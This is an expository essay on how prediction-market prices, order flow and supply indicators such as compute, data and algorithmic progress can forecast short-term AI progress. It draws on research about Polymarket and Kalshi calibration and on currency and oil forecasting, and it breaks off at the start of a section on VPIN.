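# Market prices and prediction markets as short-term indicators of AI progress

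## What market signals and supply indicators measure

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from inputs. An analyst estimates how much computing power and data the leading companies have and how fast their methods are improving, then extends past trends to predict what models they will be able to build. Forecasts can also draw on the activity of traders, who bet on which company will lead a ranking or when a model will come out, and who buy and sell chip time, shares and bonds whose value depends on AI. A market signal is a price, trading volume or pattern of buying and selling that someone reads as information about a future event. A supply indicator measures an input to AI progress.

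Supply indicators and market prices measure different things. Supply indicators describe the resources AI companies have to work with. A price depends on what traders know, what they stand to gain by finding out more, and how the exchange works. A three-month forecast of what AI will do falls within the short horizon, from a few days to about a year ahead, over which forecasters can check both kinds of evidence against what happened.

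### From a contract to a probability

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. On Polymarket, one of the largest such exchanges, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and a No share pays $1 if it does not. A new market has no price until offers for Yes and No add up to $1. For example, if one trader offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the exchange takes the combined dollar and creates one share of each kind. From then on, people trade the shares through an order book, which lists open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks).

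A contract on whether a certain company will top a ranking at the end of the month might have a best bid of $0.34 and a best ask of $0.40. Polymarket displays the midpoint, $0.37, and equates it with a 37 percent chance, but a trader who wants to deal immediately cannot get that price. Buying 100 shares at once costs $40 plus a fee, which Polymarket set for technology contracts, until 20 November 2026, at 0.04 × shares × price × (1 − price), here $0.96. The shares pay $100 if the company wins and nothing if it loses, so spending $40.96 on them makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 41 percent. Selling 100 shares immediately at $0.34 brings in $33.10 after the fee, which makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below about 33 percent. Anyone whose estimate lies between the two has no reason to take either offer, so the displayed 37 percent represents a range eight points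 wide.

The width of the band varies greatly in practice. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, analysed a third party's archive of Polymarket's order books from February to August 2026. The median gap between bid and ask was 3.8 cents, but the mean was 19.4 cents because many markets had very few offers. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket displays the last traded price instead of the midpoint, and in a quiet market that trade may be old.

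AI contracts account for a small share of prediction-market trading. The magazine Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of them on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, with about $25 million in total volume, on exchanges that together handle billions of dollars a month. Low trading volume does not necessarily make a price inaccurate. In Asterisk's sample of 6,797 contracts on useful subjects, higher volume was associated with higher accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more.

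Contract prices are also discounted for the interest traders give up while waiting for a payout. If cash earns 3.5 percent a year, a share that is certain to pay $1 in twelve months is worth about $0.97 today, so a price of 97 cents can be consistent with complete certainty. For a contract with a month left, the discount is about a third of a cent. Kalshi removes most of this discount by paying interest on open positions as well as on cash, at a variable rate that its help page lists as 3.5 percent.

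Even if trading were free and instant, a prediction market's price would not have to equal traders' average belief. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, modeled traders who disagree about how likely an event is. Each trader has a fixed budget, does not mind risk, and spends the whole budget on Yes if the event seems likelier than the price, or on No otherwise. Shares exist only in pairs, so the money on Yes must buy as many shares as the money on No. At a price p, that happens only if a fraction p of the money is on Yes. In this model, a price of $0.70 therefore means that 70 percent of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 70 percent.

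That is consistent with a wide range of mean beliefs. If those people all put the chance just above 70 percent and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the mean is 0.49. If they are all certain of it and everyone else puts the chance just below 70 percent, the mean is 0.91. Manski showed that at a price of p, the mean lies between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest for prices in the middle of the scale and narrow near the ends (0.90 to 1.00 at a price of $0.95).

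Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that for a broad class of models the price usually lies close to traders' mean belief. Manski's model assumes that traders stake everything on even the slightest disagreement with the price. If traders instead maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, they stake more the further their belief lies from the price, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by budget. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called an early version of Manski's paper something of a red herring, because a price can be the best available predictor without matching traders' average belief. This seems mostly right for forecasters, who need to know how often events happen at a given price, which only a record of outcomes can show. Manski's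 result is still a good reason not to treat a move from $0.50 to $0.60 as a ten-point change in what traders think.

### Order flow and Kyle's rule

Prices move because people trade, and order flow is one measure of that trading. It is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, over some period, by the traders who started each trade. Counting both sides would always give zero, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If the traders who started the trades bought 7,000 Yes shares in a day and sold 3,000, the day's order flow is +4,000.

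Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, supplied the standard account of how order flow enters a price. One trader, the insider, knows what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, who take the other side of every trade, see only the total of all the orders and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. A large total may come from the insider or from chance, so they move the price part of the way:

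price change = λ × net order flow

The constant λ (lambda) is half the standard deviation of the asset's value, as the market makers judge it beforehand, divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The price therefore moves more per share traded when an insider might know more, and less when there is more random trading.

Suppose a contract trades at $0.40, the market makers' uncertainty about its value has a standard deviation of 20 cents, and noise orders have one of 10,000 shares. Then λ is one cent per 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that the contract is worth $0.60 will, by Kyle's formula, buy 10,000 shares. If the noise traders happen to sell 6,000 that day, order flow is +4,000 and the price rises to $0.44. (Kyle assumed values that follow a bell curve, whereas a prediction contract ends at $0 or $1, so the straight-line rule is only an approximation here.)

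An observer who learns about the +4,000 afterwards gains nothing from it, because the price already includes those four cents. In Kyle's model prices form a martingale, so the best forecast of the next price is the current one, whatever the past order flow was. A test on Polymarket fits this. Dubach reports that Young (2026) fed 43 measures of trading activity and order flow from a large cryptocurrency exchange into a model of 15-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin. The model did slightly worse than the probability already implied by Polymarket's order book.

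Past order flow can help an observer forecast price changes in two situations. The first is when the price adjusts slowly. *News Trading and Speed* (2012) models an informed trader who reacts to news faster than everyone else, and that trader's order flow forecasts price changes, but only over the very short run. The second is when the observer can see who is trading. Kyle's market makers cannot distinguish the insider's purchase of 10,000 shares from the noise traders' net sale of 6,000. Anyone who could would know immediately that the contract was worth $0.60 and that its price had another 16 cents to rise.

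This second possibility is more plausible on a prediction market than on a stock exchange. Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow an account from trade to trade, usually without knowing who owns it. Dubach matched 24.5 million published trades with their settlement records, and the two sources agreed in every case on which side started the trade. Dubach also cites Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026), who concluded that a few percent of accounts are responsible for most of the adjustment of Polymarket's prices to new information. If those accounts stay the same over time, watching them is more informative than watching the total.

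### What traders will pay to find out

Kyle's insider gets information for free, but most traders have to work for it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that this limits how much information any price can contain. If prices reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could get the same information from prices for free. But if nobody did research, prices would contain none of that information, and somebody could profit by starting. The market therefore settles where prices only partly reflect costly information, and researchers are compensated by trading on the rest.

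In the example that Grossman and Stiglitz solved in full, the price fails to reflect a fraction (e^(2ac) − 1)/n of the discoverable information, where c is the cost of the research, a is traders' risk aversion, and n is the quality of what the research finds relative to what stays unknowable. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, that fraction is about 11 percent. If the cost doubles, it rises to 22 percent. The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula because more of it makes the price less informative, which leads more traders to do research, and the two effects cancel. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove these results in general, but their argument does not depend on the particular numbers.

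The argument suggests that AI market prices will be good on some subjects and poor on others. In the example above, the insider's expected profit by Kyle's formula is $1,000. That would not pay for a month of an analyst's time, let alone the computing power to run a benchmark on several models. But it could still make the trade worthwhile for an employee who already knows next week's launch date and paid nothing to learn it. Prices in small AI markets should therefore reflect what insiders already know more than what outsiders could work out, at least where employers and exchanges fail to stop insiders from trading.

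### Three inputs and four outcomes

Information about inputs reaches the public in a different way. There are three main supply indicators.

Analysts measure the computing used to train a model in arithmetic operations. They estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Chip makers report sales within weeks of the end of a quarter, but estimates for a particular model mostly come after its release, and the leading companies seldom publish these numbers.

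The usual measure of data is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training set, sometimes corrected for quality and repetition. Developers who publish their models' weights often disclose this number at release, but outsiders may never learn it for the leading closed models.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computing power. Researchers estimate it by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well. Because they need a series of finished models, the estimate describes the past year or more.

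All three numbers can be useful even when they are published late, because companies order chips long before they train a model on them. Last quarter's sales may bear on a model that comes out next year. To estimate results from inputs, forecasters rely on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the computing power and data used to train it. These curves don't predict when a model will be released.

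The choice of outcome to forecast therefore matters. A company decides when to release a model, and a rival's launch or a failed safety test can change that date within days. A few people inside the company know the date in advance. Leaderboard rank is relative, so if every company doubles its computing power, all the models may improve without changing rank. The rank that counts for a contract also depends on the resolution rule, which specifies the source, when it is checked and how ties are broken. A benchmark score is absolute, so it is more closely tied to inputs such as computing power, but it also varies with the tools and the number of attempts that the tester allows. By AI progress, most people mean underlying capability, which nobody observes directly. The closest measure is a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds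 from many benchmarks.

A market can therefore predict leaderboard rank very well and still be useless for measuring capability. The price of a contract on which company will rank first does not measure how fast AI is improving.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 gets 0.25. (Some economists double all of these numbers, which matters only when comparing scores across papers.)

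Calibration measures how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If 20 contracts trade at $0.70 and 14 of the events happen, the prices are well calibrated. If only 10 happen, the prices were too high. Good calibration is easy to achieve without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Where half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated. Another who says 90 percent for half the events and 10 percent for the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.25.

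Any forecast should also be compared with a simple baseline, such as a persistence forecast, which assumes that the present state will continue. For example, it might predict that the company leading a ranking today will still lead at the end of the month. Suppose the leader changes in 3 months out of 12. A persistence forecast that always gives the current leader a 100 percent chance scores 0.25, while one that gives the leader 75 percent, in line with the record, scores 0.19. A market that scores 0.22 would do better than the first but worse than the second, so a claim that prices "beat persistence" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

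### Does one forecast add to the other?

Even if prices score better than a forecast from inputs, the inputs can still be useful if their forecast contains information that prices lack. Economists check this with an encompassing test, a regression that shows whether one forecast adds information once another is known. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, adapted the method to probabilities. They regress the outcome on both forecasts, and the first encompasses the second if the second gets a weight of zero.

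Their regressions are linear. For a price and a supply indicator, which come in different units, a logistic version is more convenient:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the price) + c × (supply indicator)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent and 0.41 at 60 percent. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the best forecast is the price itself. If c is 0.5 instead, a price of $0.60 becomes a forecast of 71 percent when the indicator is one standard deviation above its average and 48 percent when it is one standard deviation below.

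| Weight on the price (b) | Weight on the supply indicator (c) | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Close to zero | Replace: use the price alone |
| Clearly positive | Clearly different from zero | Complement: use both |
| Close to zero | Clearly different from zero | Ignore the price |

If both weights are close to zero, the forecaster has to rely on persistence or the average of past cases. The regression should include persistence as a third term. Otherwise, a contract on the leading company may have a large b merely because traders can see who is leading.

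The weight on the price has to be free to take any value. Clements and Harvey found that common shortcuts, such as forcing the two weights to add up to one, can give the wrong result when forecasts don't come from a fitted statistical model, as is the case with market prices. They also found that a forecast can receive weight only because it is a proxy for something the other forecast leaves out. A positive c on chip sales would show that the price leaves out something correlated with chip sales, which might be investors' enthusiasm rather than computing power. The indicator's value must also be one that people could have known on the day of the price, because using a figure released six months later would make inputs look like far better predictors than they were.

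The harder problem is getting enough cases. An estimate counts as "close to zero" only if its margin of error is small; with a large margin, the result is inconclusive. By an old rule of thumb, logistic regression needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight. Two weights would therefore need about 20 changes of leader, which at three a year would take almost seven years of monthly contracts. Contracts that all depend on the same model launch do not help much, because they amount to one case.

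Even a firm "replace" would need careful interpretation. Traders can read chip sales too, and c may be zero because some of them do and have already moved the price. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, the price will keep reflecting this information only as long as someone finds it worthwhile to watch the inputs.

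## Currencies and oil: order flow, futures prices and supply data compared

The markets for foreign exchange and crude oil are much older and larger than those for AI, and economists have compared trading signals with fundamentals in both for decades. Fundamentals are the economic data that ought to determine a price, such as interest rates for a currency or production for oil. The usual benchmark is the no-change forecast, a persistence forecast that uses today's price as the prediction for any future date. Economists also call it the random walk forecast, because it is the best available if a price moves in steps unrelated to anything already known.

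### Fundamentals against a random walk

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies*, tested how well leading models could forecast exchange rates. The main ones were monetary models, which treat an exchange rate as the relative price of two countries' money. In the most general version, the rate depends on the differences between the two countries in money supply, output, short-term interest rates and expected inflation, and on both countries' trade balances. Meese and Rogoff also tested purely statistical models that extrapolate from past data.

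They estimated each model on the data up to a certain month, made forecasts for one to twelve months ahead, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. They did this for the dollar against the pound, the mark and the yen, and for a trade-weighted average of the dollar's exchange rates. A random walk did as well as any of the models.

Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of the money supply and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Errors in forecasting these fundamentals therefore cannot explain the models' failure. The link between fundamentals and exchange rates was too weak or too unstable to be useful. In a follow-up with data to 1984, *Was it Real?*, the models did somewhat less badly during the Reagan years.

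Newer tests have not overturned the result. *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux* (Cheung, Chinn and colleagues, 2017) added newer models, more currencies, and horizons of up to five years. No model consistently had a lower squared error than a random walk, although purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates drift towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries, did fairly well. Some models predicted the direction of change better than chance, but a model that worked in one period often failed in the next.

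Interest rates can still affect currencies. Traders read the same statistics as economists, so today's exchange rate already reflects them, and later changes come mostly from news.

### Order flow and the day's price change

*Order Flow and Exchange Rate Dynamics* (Evans and Lyons, 2002) looks at trading instead. Currency dealers at banks take customer orders that nobody else sees, then trade with one another to spread the risk. The paper models this as a day with three rounds. In the first, customers place their orders. In the second, dealers trade among themselves, and they can all work out from the total of those trades whether customers were buying or selling overall. If customers bought dollars overall, somebody has to sell those dollars by the end of the day, so in the third round dealers raise the price until the public is willing to sell. The day's price change equals the day's public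 news plus a constant times the order flow between dealers, the same form as Kyle's rule.

The data came from Reuters Dealing 2000-1, an electronic system on which dealers asked each other for quotes, and covered 1 May to 31 August 1996. Evans and Lyons's figures imply that the system carried about 40 percent of all trading in the major currencies. They counted each trade as +1 if the dealer who started it bought dollars and −1 if that dealer sold them, because the records did not include the size of each trade. Then they fitted an equation to the daily totals:

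change in log exchange rate = β₁ × change in interest-rate gap + β₂ × order flow + error

The equation with order flow accounted for 64 percent of the variance of daily changes in the mark-dollar rate and 46 percent for the yen-dollar rate. Without order flow, it accounted for 1 percent or less. On a day with 1,000 more purchases of dollars than sales, the dollar rose by about 2.1 percent against the mark. At the average trade size of $3.9 million, that is about half a percent per $1 billion of net buying.

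These numbers are remarkable because researchers had been able to explain almost nothing about exchange rates over periods shorter than a year. However, the data cover only four months, or fewer than 90 trading days.

### Explaining a change and forecasting it

Evans and Lyons matched the order flow between 4 p.m. on one day and 4 p.m. on the next with the price change over the same 24 hours. Suppose that at 4 p.m. on Tuesday the count shows 1,000 more purchases than sales. An analyst can now explain why the dollar rose by 2 percent, but it has already risen. To predict Wednesday's change from the same equation, the analyst would need Wednesday's order flow. Forecasting requires a different regression:

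next day's price change = a + b × today's order flow + error

If dealers adjust the price fully by the end of the day and nobody can predict the next day's order flow, b is zero no matter how well the first equation fits. A good fit on the same day also doesn't show that order flow moves the price, since some dealers may buy dollars because the price is rising.

An earlier version of the article, which Evans and Lyons circulated in 1999, did report significantly better short-horizon forecasts than a random walk. But an equation that uses same-day order flow can produce such forecasts only if it is given the order flow for the days being forecast. Meese and Rogoff likewise gave their models data from the forecast period.

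Evans and Lyons made a stronger claim in *Meese-Rogoff Redux* (2005), this time using the orders of Citibank's own customers and only information available when each forecast was made. Over a three-year test, their forecasts beat a random walk at horizons from one day to one month, and accounted for almost 16 percent of the variance of monthly exchange-rate changes. In *Exchange Rate Fundamentals and Order Flow* (2007), they found that the bank's customer orders could also forecast output growth, money growth and inflation. This suggests how the exchange-rate forecasts might work. A company that is about to import more buys foreign currency before any statistics office counts the imports. Its bank sees the order, and the rest of the market learns about it only gradually.

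Sager and Taylor (2008), in *Commercially Available Order Flow Data and Exchange Rate Movements: Caveat Emptor*, tested data that an outsider could get. They found little evidence that order flow between dealers can forecast exchange rates, as the theory would lead one to expect. Their results also cast considerable doubt on the practical value of the customer order data sold to the wider market.

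The Citibank results and Sager and Taylor's are compatible, because Citibank's records were private, while other buyers can trade on data that is for sale until no profit is left. But this explanation is also a convenient defense of the Citibank results, since outsiders cannot easily check a result that depends on one bank's confidential records.

Using a year of live Reuters data on trading in three exchange rates, Rime, Sarno and Sojli (2009) concluded that order flow was a powerful predictor of daily movements. They judged the forecasts by the returns a trader could have earned for the risk taken, rather than by squared error. A forecast that has a correlation of 0.1 with the next day's change lowers squared error by only 1 percent. Yet a trader who bet on it every day would, before costs, earn an average yearly return about 1.6 times its standard deviation (0.1 × √252 trading days), which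 is better than most funds achieve. However, a year of data is too short to establish a correlation that small, because it would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

The disagreement over order flow is partly about what counts as a good forecast. A 1 percent cut in squared error is almost useless to someone who wants to know where the dollar will be next month, even if a bank could make money from it.

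### Oil futures against today's price

A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery at a later date, so the price of a twelve-month oil contract looks like the market's forecast of the oil price in a year. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund have both used oil futures prices as forecasts. *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) tests whether this use is justified, with contracts traded in New York and forecasts for January 1991 to February 2007.

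The futures price was slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast at three months and less accurate at one, six, nine and twelve months. At twelve months, its mean squared error was 17 percent higher. It got the direction of change right 44 percent of the time at one month and 54 percent at twelve. None of the differences in squared error was statistically significant, even with more than 190 months of data, so it is fair to conclude that futures prices were no better than the no-change forecast, but not that they were worse.

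Professional forecasters did much worse than either. Alquist and Kilian also tested the average forecast from a monthly survey of about 70 to 100 private firms. Its squared error exceeded that of the no-change forecast by 57 percent at three months and 64 percent at twelve months.

Futures prices did poorly mainly because the gap between them and the current (spot) price varied so much. Alquist and Kilian traced this variation to inventories. Refiners store crude so that they can keep working if supplies fail. When they fear a shortage, they pay more for oil they can store now, and the spot price rises relative to the futures price. The gap therefore reflects the value of having oil in storage as well as the price traders expect. It had a correlation of up to 81 percent with a separate estimate of this precautionary demand, which Kilian had derived without any futures data. Much of the information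 in the futures price was therefore about how worried buyers were at the time.

Alquist and Kilian left out contracts longer than a year because so few were traded. People in the oil industry told them that one trader could easily move the price by several dollars in a day by signing a couple of medium-term contracts. Politicians and central bankers had nevertheless been citing six-year futures as evidence of long-term supply.

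### Production, inventories and demand

*Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2011) tested whether data on the physical market could produce better forecasts. It used a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. The model covered demand as well as supply, using four monthly series: growth in world oil production, the change in oil inventories, an index of global economic activity based on shipping rates, and the price of oil after inflation.

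A fair test had to use the figures that forecasters had at the time. Some oil statistics appear up to six months late, and the figure for a month's world oil production is revised nine times on average. Baumeister and Kilian used old issues of a monthly US government report to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known in each month from 1991 to 2010.

For the price that US refiners paid for imported crude, the VAR's squared error was 25 percent lower than the no-change forecast's at one month and 19 percent lower at three. The two errors were about equal at nine months, and the VAR's was 3 percent lower at twelve. Forecasts based on futures prices reduced the error by 0 to 9 percent relative to the no-change forecast. The reductions were larger at longer horizons, but none was statistically significant.

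Baumeister and Kilian also forecast the price of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark crude that Alquist and Kilian had studied. Their best WTI model used two years of past values and a correction against overfitting. The table shows the change in squared error relative to a no-change forecast, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Months ahead | Alquist and Kilian: futures price, 1991–2007 | Baumeister and Kilian: production, inventories, activity and past prices, 1992–2010 |
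|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | −14% |
| 3 | −3% | −13% |
| 6 | +7% | −6% |
| 9 | +16% | −5% |
| 12 | +17% | −5% |

The results in the second column are much better, but they overstate what the physical data contributed. A model using only past WTI prices lowered the squared error by 8 to 10 percent at every horizon. Adding production, inventories and shipping rates therefore improved the forecast by about five percentage points at one and three months, and made it slightly worse from six months on. These data helped more with the price of imported crude, where the VAR lowered the error by 25 percent at one month and models based on past prices alone lowered it by at most about 10 percent.

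The two columns also use different benchmarks. Alquist and Kilian used end-of-month prices, while Baumeister and Kilian used monthly averages, so their no-change forecast was the average of the month just past. A forecaster at the end of the month knows a more recent price. If the daily price follows a random walk, the expected squared error at a horizon of h months is proportional to h − 1/3 for a forecast from the monthly average and h − 2/3 for a forecast from the latest price. Switching to the latest price would then cut the error by 50 percent at one month, 12.5 percent at three and 3 percent at twelve. On that assumption, a forecaster who used the latest WTI price would have done much better than the VAR at one month and about as well at three.

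In one-month forecasts for imported crude, much of the model's gain over the no-change forecast came from 2008 to 2010, when the price of oil soared and then collapsed. The model predicted the direction of both moves but not their size. In the sixteen years before that, it was only a little better than the no-change forecast.

The late arrival of production figures did little harm to the forecasts. When Baumeister and Kilian gave the model the final production figures instead of the preliminary ones, its one-month forecast error barely changed. The only correction that helped much was to the price of imported crude, which also comes out late. Either world production changes so slowly that an old figure is good enough, or it contributes little to the forecast.

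At short horizons, recent changes in the prices of other industrial raw materials predicted oil prices as well as the physical data did. These prices are also market signals, and they are available immediately. In Baumeister and Kilian's tests, using them lowered the squared error at three months by more than the VAR did, although the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Raw materials and oil both become more expensive when the world economy is growing quickly, so raw material prices serve as an early measure of demand. Baumeister and Kilian warned that the method would probably fail in a crisis specific to oil, such as the one in Libya in 2011.

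Later work has increasingly combined these sources. Baumeister, Kilian and Lee, in *Are There Gains from Pooling Real-Time Oil Price Forecasts?*, averaged five leading models and found that pooled forecasts had a squared error 3 to 29 percent below that of the no-change forecast. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) repeated a similar exercise by Baumeister and Kilian with about five more years of data, to the end of 2017. They confirmed the general findings, and their forecasts did even better at longer horizons, which they attributed to how they estimated the futures curve, the set of prices for all delivery dates. Futures prices seem more useful than Alquist and Kilian's sample suggested, at least when forecasters smooth them and use them alongside other data. In terms of the encompassing test, oil is closest to the case where a forecaster should use both futures prices and other data.

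### How far AI markets resemble these two

In oil, physical data were strongest at one to three months, and futures prices did relatively better as the horizon approached a year. This is the reverse of the natural expectation that prices do best at short horizons and inputs at long ones. In currencies, public fundamentals did not reliably beat the no-change forecast at any horizon up to a year, and the best evidence for order flow comes from private customer orders at up to a month. The oil result probably does not transfer to AI, because inventories can affect the price of oil within weeks, whereas chips bought today may not produce a new model until next year.

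AI contracts are traded much less than currencies or oil. Around the time of Evans and Lyons's study, traders exchanged about $300 billion a day in the mark-dollar market alone. The AI contracts that Asterisk counted had a total volume of about $25 million. Their thin trading makes them more like the long-dated oil futures that Alquist and Kilian excluded, where a single trader could move the price.

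Order data are easier to get for prediction markets than they were for currencies, because anyone can follow an account on Polymarket, whereas only Citibank could see its customers' orders. This makes the research easier to check, but Sager and Taylor's warning applies because other traders can follow the same accounts. A pattern in public order flow is most likely to last where the profits are too small to attract many traders, and the profits on AI contracts may well be that small.

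Supply is harder to measure for AI than for oil. Statistics offices count barrels every month, and one barrel of a given grade is much like another. No such count exists for the computing power used in training, and algorithmic progress keeps changing what each unit of it can achieve. The closest equivalent to an oil inventory is a company's finished but unreleased models. Knowing what these are would be very useful for forecasting next month's leaderboard, but usually only insiders do.

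The no-change forecast should be easier to beat for AI than for oil. Anyone who expects oil to be more expensive in three months can buy some now and store it, which raises today's price until it includes most of the expected increase. A leaderboard ranking cannot be stored, so if traders learn that a rival will release a stronger model in two weeks, the contract price changes immediately but the ranking stays the same until the release. Unused chip time cannot be stored either, so futures on chip rental may be better forecasts than oil futures have been.

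## Trade records from Polymarket and Kalshi

Researchers have several years of trades from Polymarket and Kalshi, along with the outcome of almost every contract, so they can check whether events happen as often as prices imply. Most of these trades are bets on sport, cryptocurrency and politics.

### What a price of 70 cents has meant

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured calibration with 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject, time left until the contract resolved, and trade size, then ran the logistic encompassing regression on each group with the price as the only forecast. Prices are well calibrated if the constant, a, is 0 and the weight on the price, b, is 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so favorites win more often than their prices imply, and if b is below 1, prices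 are too extreme.

On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Subject mattered too. Political prices were too close to 50 percent at nearly every horizon, and b was 1.83 for trades between two days and a month before closing. At a price of 70 cents, the odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 percent. The same calculation with Le's other estimates of b gives these corrected probabilities for a 70-cent contract:

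| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 74% | 72% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 71% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 71% | 72% | 69% |

These numbers assume that a is zero, which is only roughly true. They are also less precise than you would expect from millions of trades, because all the trades on one election share the same outcome. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in b was noise. The result for politics still held, and it also appears on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table are not worth acting on.

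Le also found that prices in Kalshi's political contracts were further from the actual probabilities in larger trades. For trades of a single contract, b was 1.19, so a 70-cent price meant a probability of about 73 percent. For trades of more than 100 contracts, b was 1.74, and the same price meant about 81 percent. This is surprising because in standard models large trades come from people who know more and should bring prices closer to the truth. Le suggests that traders with strong and opposing political convictions may keep prices close to 50 cents. The gap is small or absent in Kalshi's other subjects, and the gap in Polymarket's political contracts is not statistically robust.

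None of Le's six subjects is technology or AI, so the study gives no correction for AI contracts. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a residual category that holds 42.5 percent of the markets, and Le left that category out of the comparison. Outside politics, the corrections with two to seven days left are one to three points, so treating a 70-cent AI contract in its last week as a 70 percent chance seems reasonable. With more than a month left, the true probability could easily be several points higher.

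Political prices were informative despite their poor calibration. Their Brier score was 0.119, the best of the six subjects, while sports prices scored 0.185 with almost perfect calibration. Political prices were much better at separating events that happened from events that did not. Perfect calibration would have improved their score by only 0.024.

Showing that prices beat another forecast is harder. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, an economist who studied contracts on whether companies would beat earnings expectations says that, a day before the announcement, prediction markets were right 78 percent of the time and Wall Street analysts 62 percent. Large US companies beat expectations roughly three quarters of the time, so someone who always answered yes might have done nearly as well as the market.

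### Longshot bias

Bettors on horse races pay too much for outsiders and too little for favorites, a pattern called longshot bias. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern in a complete archive of Polymarket's first-generation exchange, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. The archive holds 1.2 billion trade records from 1.3 million markets. On average, shares priced between 20 and 30 cents paid out 0.3 cents less than they cost, and shares priced between 80 and 90 cents paid out 1.0 cent more.

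A gain of one cent is too small to exploit in most markets. Until November 2026, Polymarket charged a fee of half a cent on technology contracts priced at 85 cents, and a trader who buys at the asking price also pays half the gap between bid and ask, typically another two cents. The average is probably much smaller than Le's correction for politics because it combines all subjects and horizons, including huge numbers of sports and cryptocurrency trades.

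### Which side started the trade

To compute order flow, a researcher has to know whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Many exchange records omit this, so researchers guess from prices. The tick rule counts a trade as a purchase if its price is higher than the previous trade's and as a sale if it is lower. If the price has not changed, the trade is classified the same way as the previous one. Another method, bulk volume classification, divides the trading in each short interval between purchases and sales according to how far the price moved.

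Polymarket's blockchain records show whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade. Qin and Yang used them to check both methods on 202 million trades and found that the tick rule was right 49.8 percent of the time and bulk classification 50.5 percent, no better than random guessing. They attribute this to long runs of trades in the same direction at the same price. If twenty people in a row buy at 50 cents, the price doesn't change, so the tick rule keeps using its classification from before the run.

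Dubach got much better results from the same methods. On 16.6 million trades from twelve days in 2026, the tick rule had an accuracy of 77 percent and bulk classification 67 percent, where accuracy is the average of the success rates for purchases and sales. A third method, which compares each trade with the midpoint between bid and ask, reached 94 percent. On the two days that overlap with Qin and Yang's archive, the tick rule was right for about 70 percent of trades.

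Dubach could not reconcile the two studies, which select and count trades differently. Qin and Yang once got a figure of 69 percent for a heavily traded sample, which they now attribute to the choice of sample. Their coin-toss result may reflect how they coded the trades more than how people trade, although they checked for one such problem.

Polymarket's public feed now shows which side started each trade, so anyone following order flow on an AI contract can mostly avoid guessing trade direction. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), an earlier study by Dubach, had to guess it from changes in the order book and got it right in only about 59 percent of five-second intervals.

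The feed still needs one adjustment, which is to count purchases of No as sales of Yes. Between 81 and 86 percent of the orders that start trades are purchases, largely because people who doubt an event tend to buy No rather than sell Yes. Subtracting sales from purchases without this adjustment would therefore make nearly every outcome look popular.

### VPIN and forecast errors

VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", measures how one-sided trading is. The analyst divides a market's trades into buckets of equal volume and calculates:

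VPIN = average over all buckets of |shares bought − shares sold| / total shares

A bucket with 7,000 shares bought and 3,000 sold scores 0.4, and one with only purchases scores 1. The measure is based on the idea that people with the same private information all trade in the same direction, while other traders' purchases and sales roughly cancel out.

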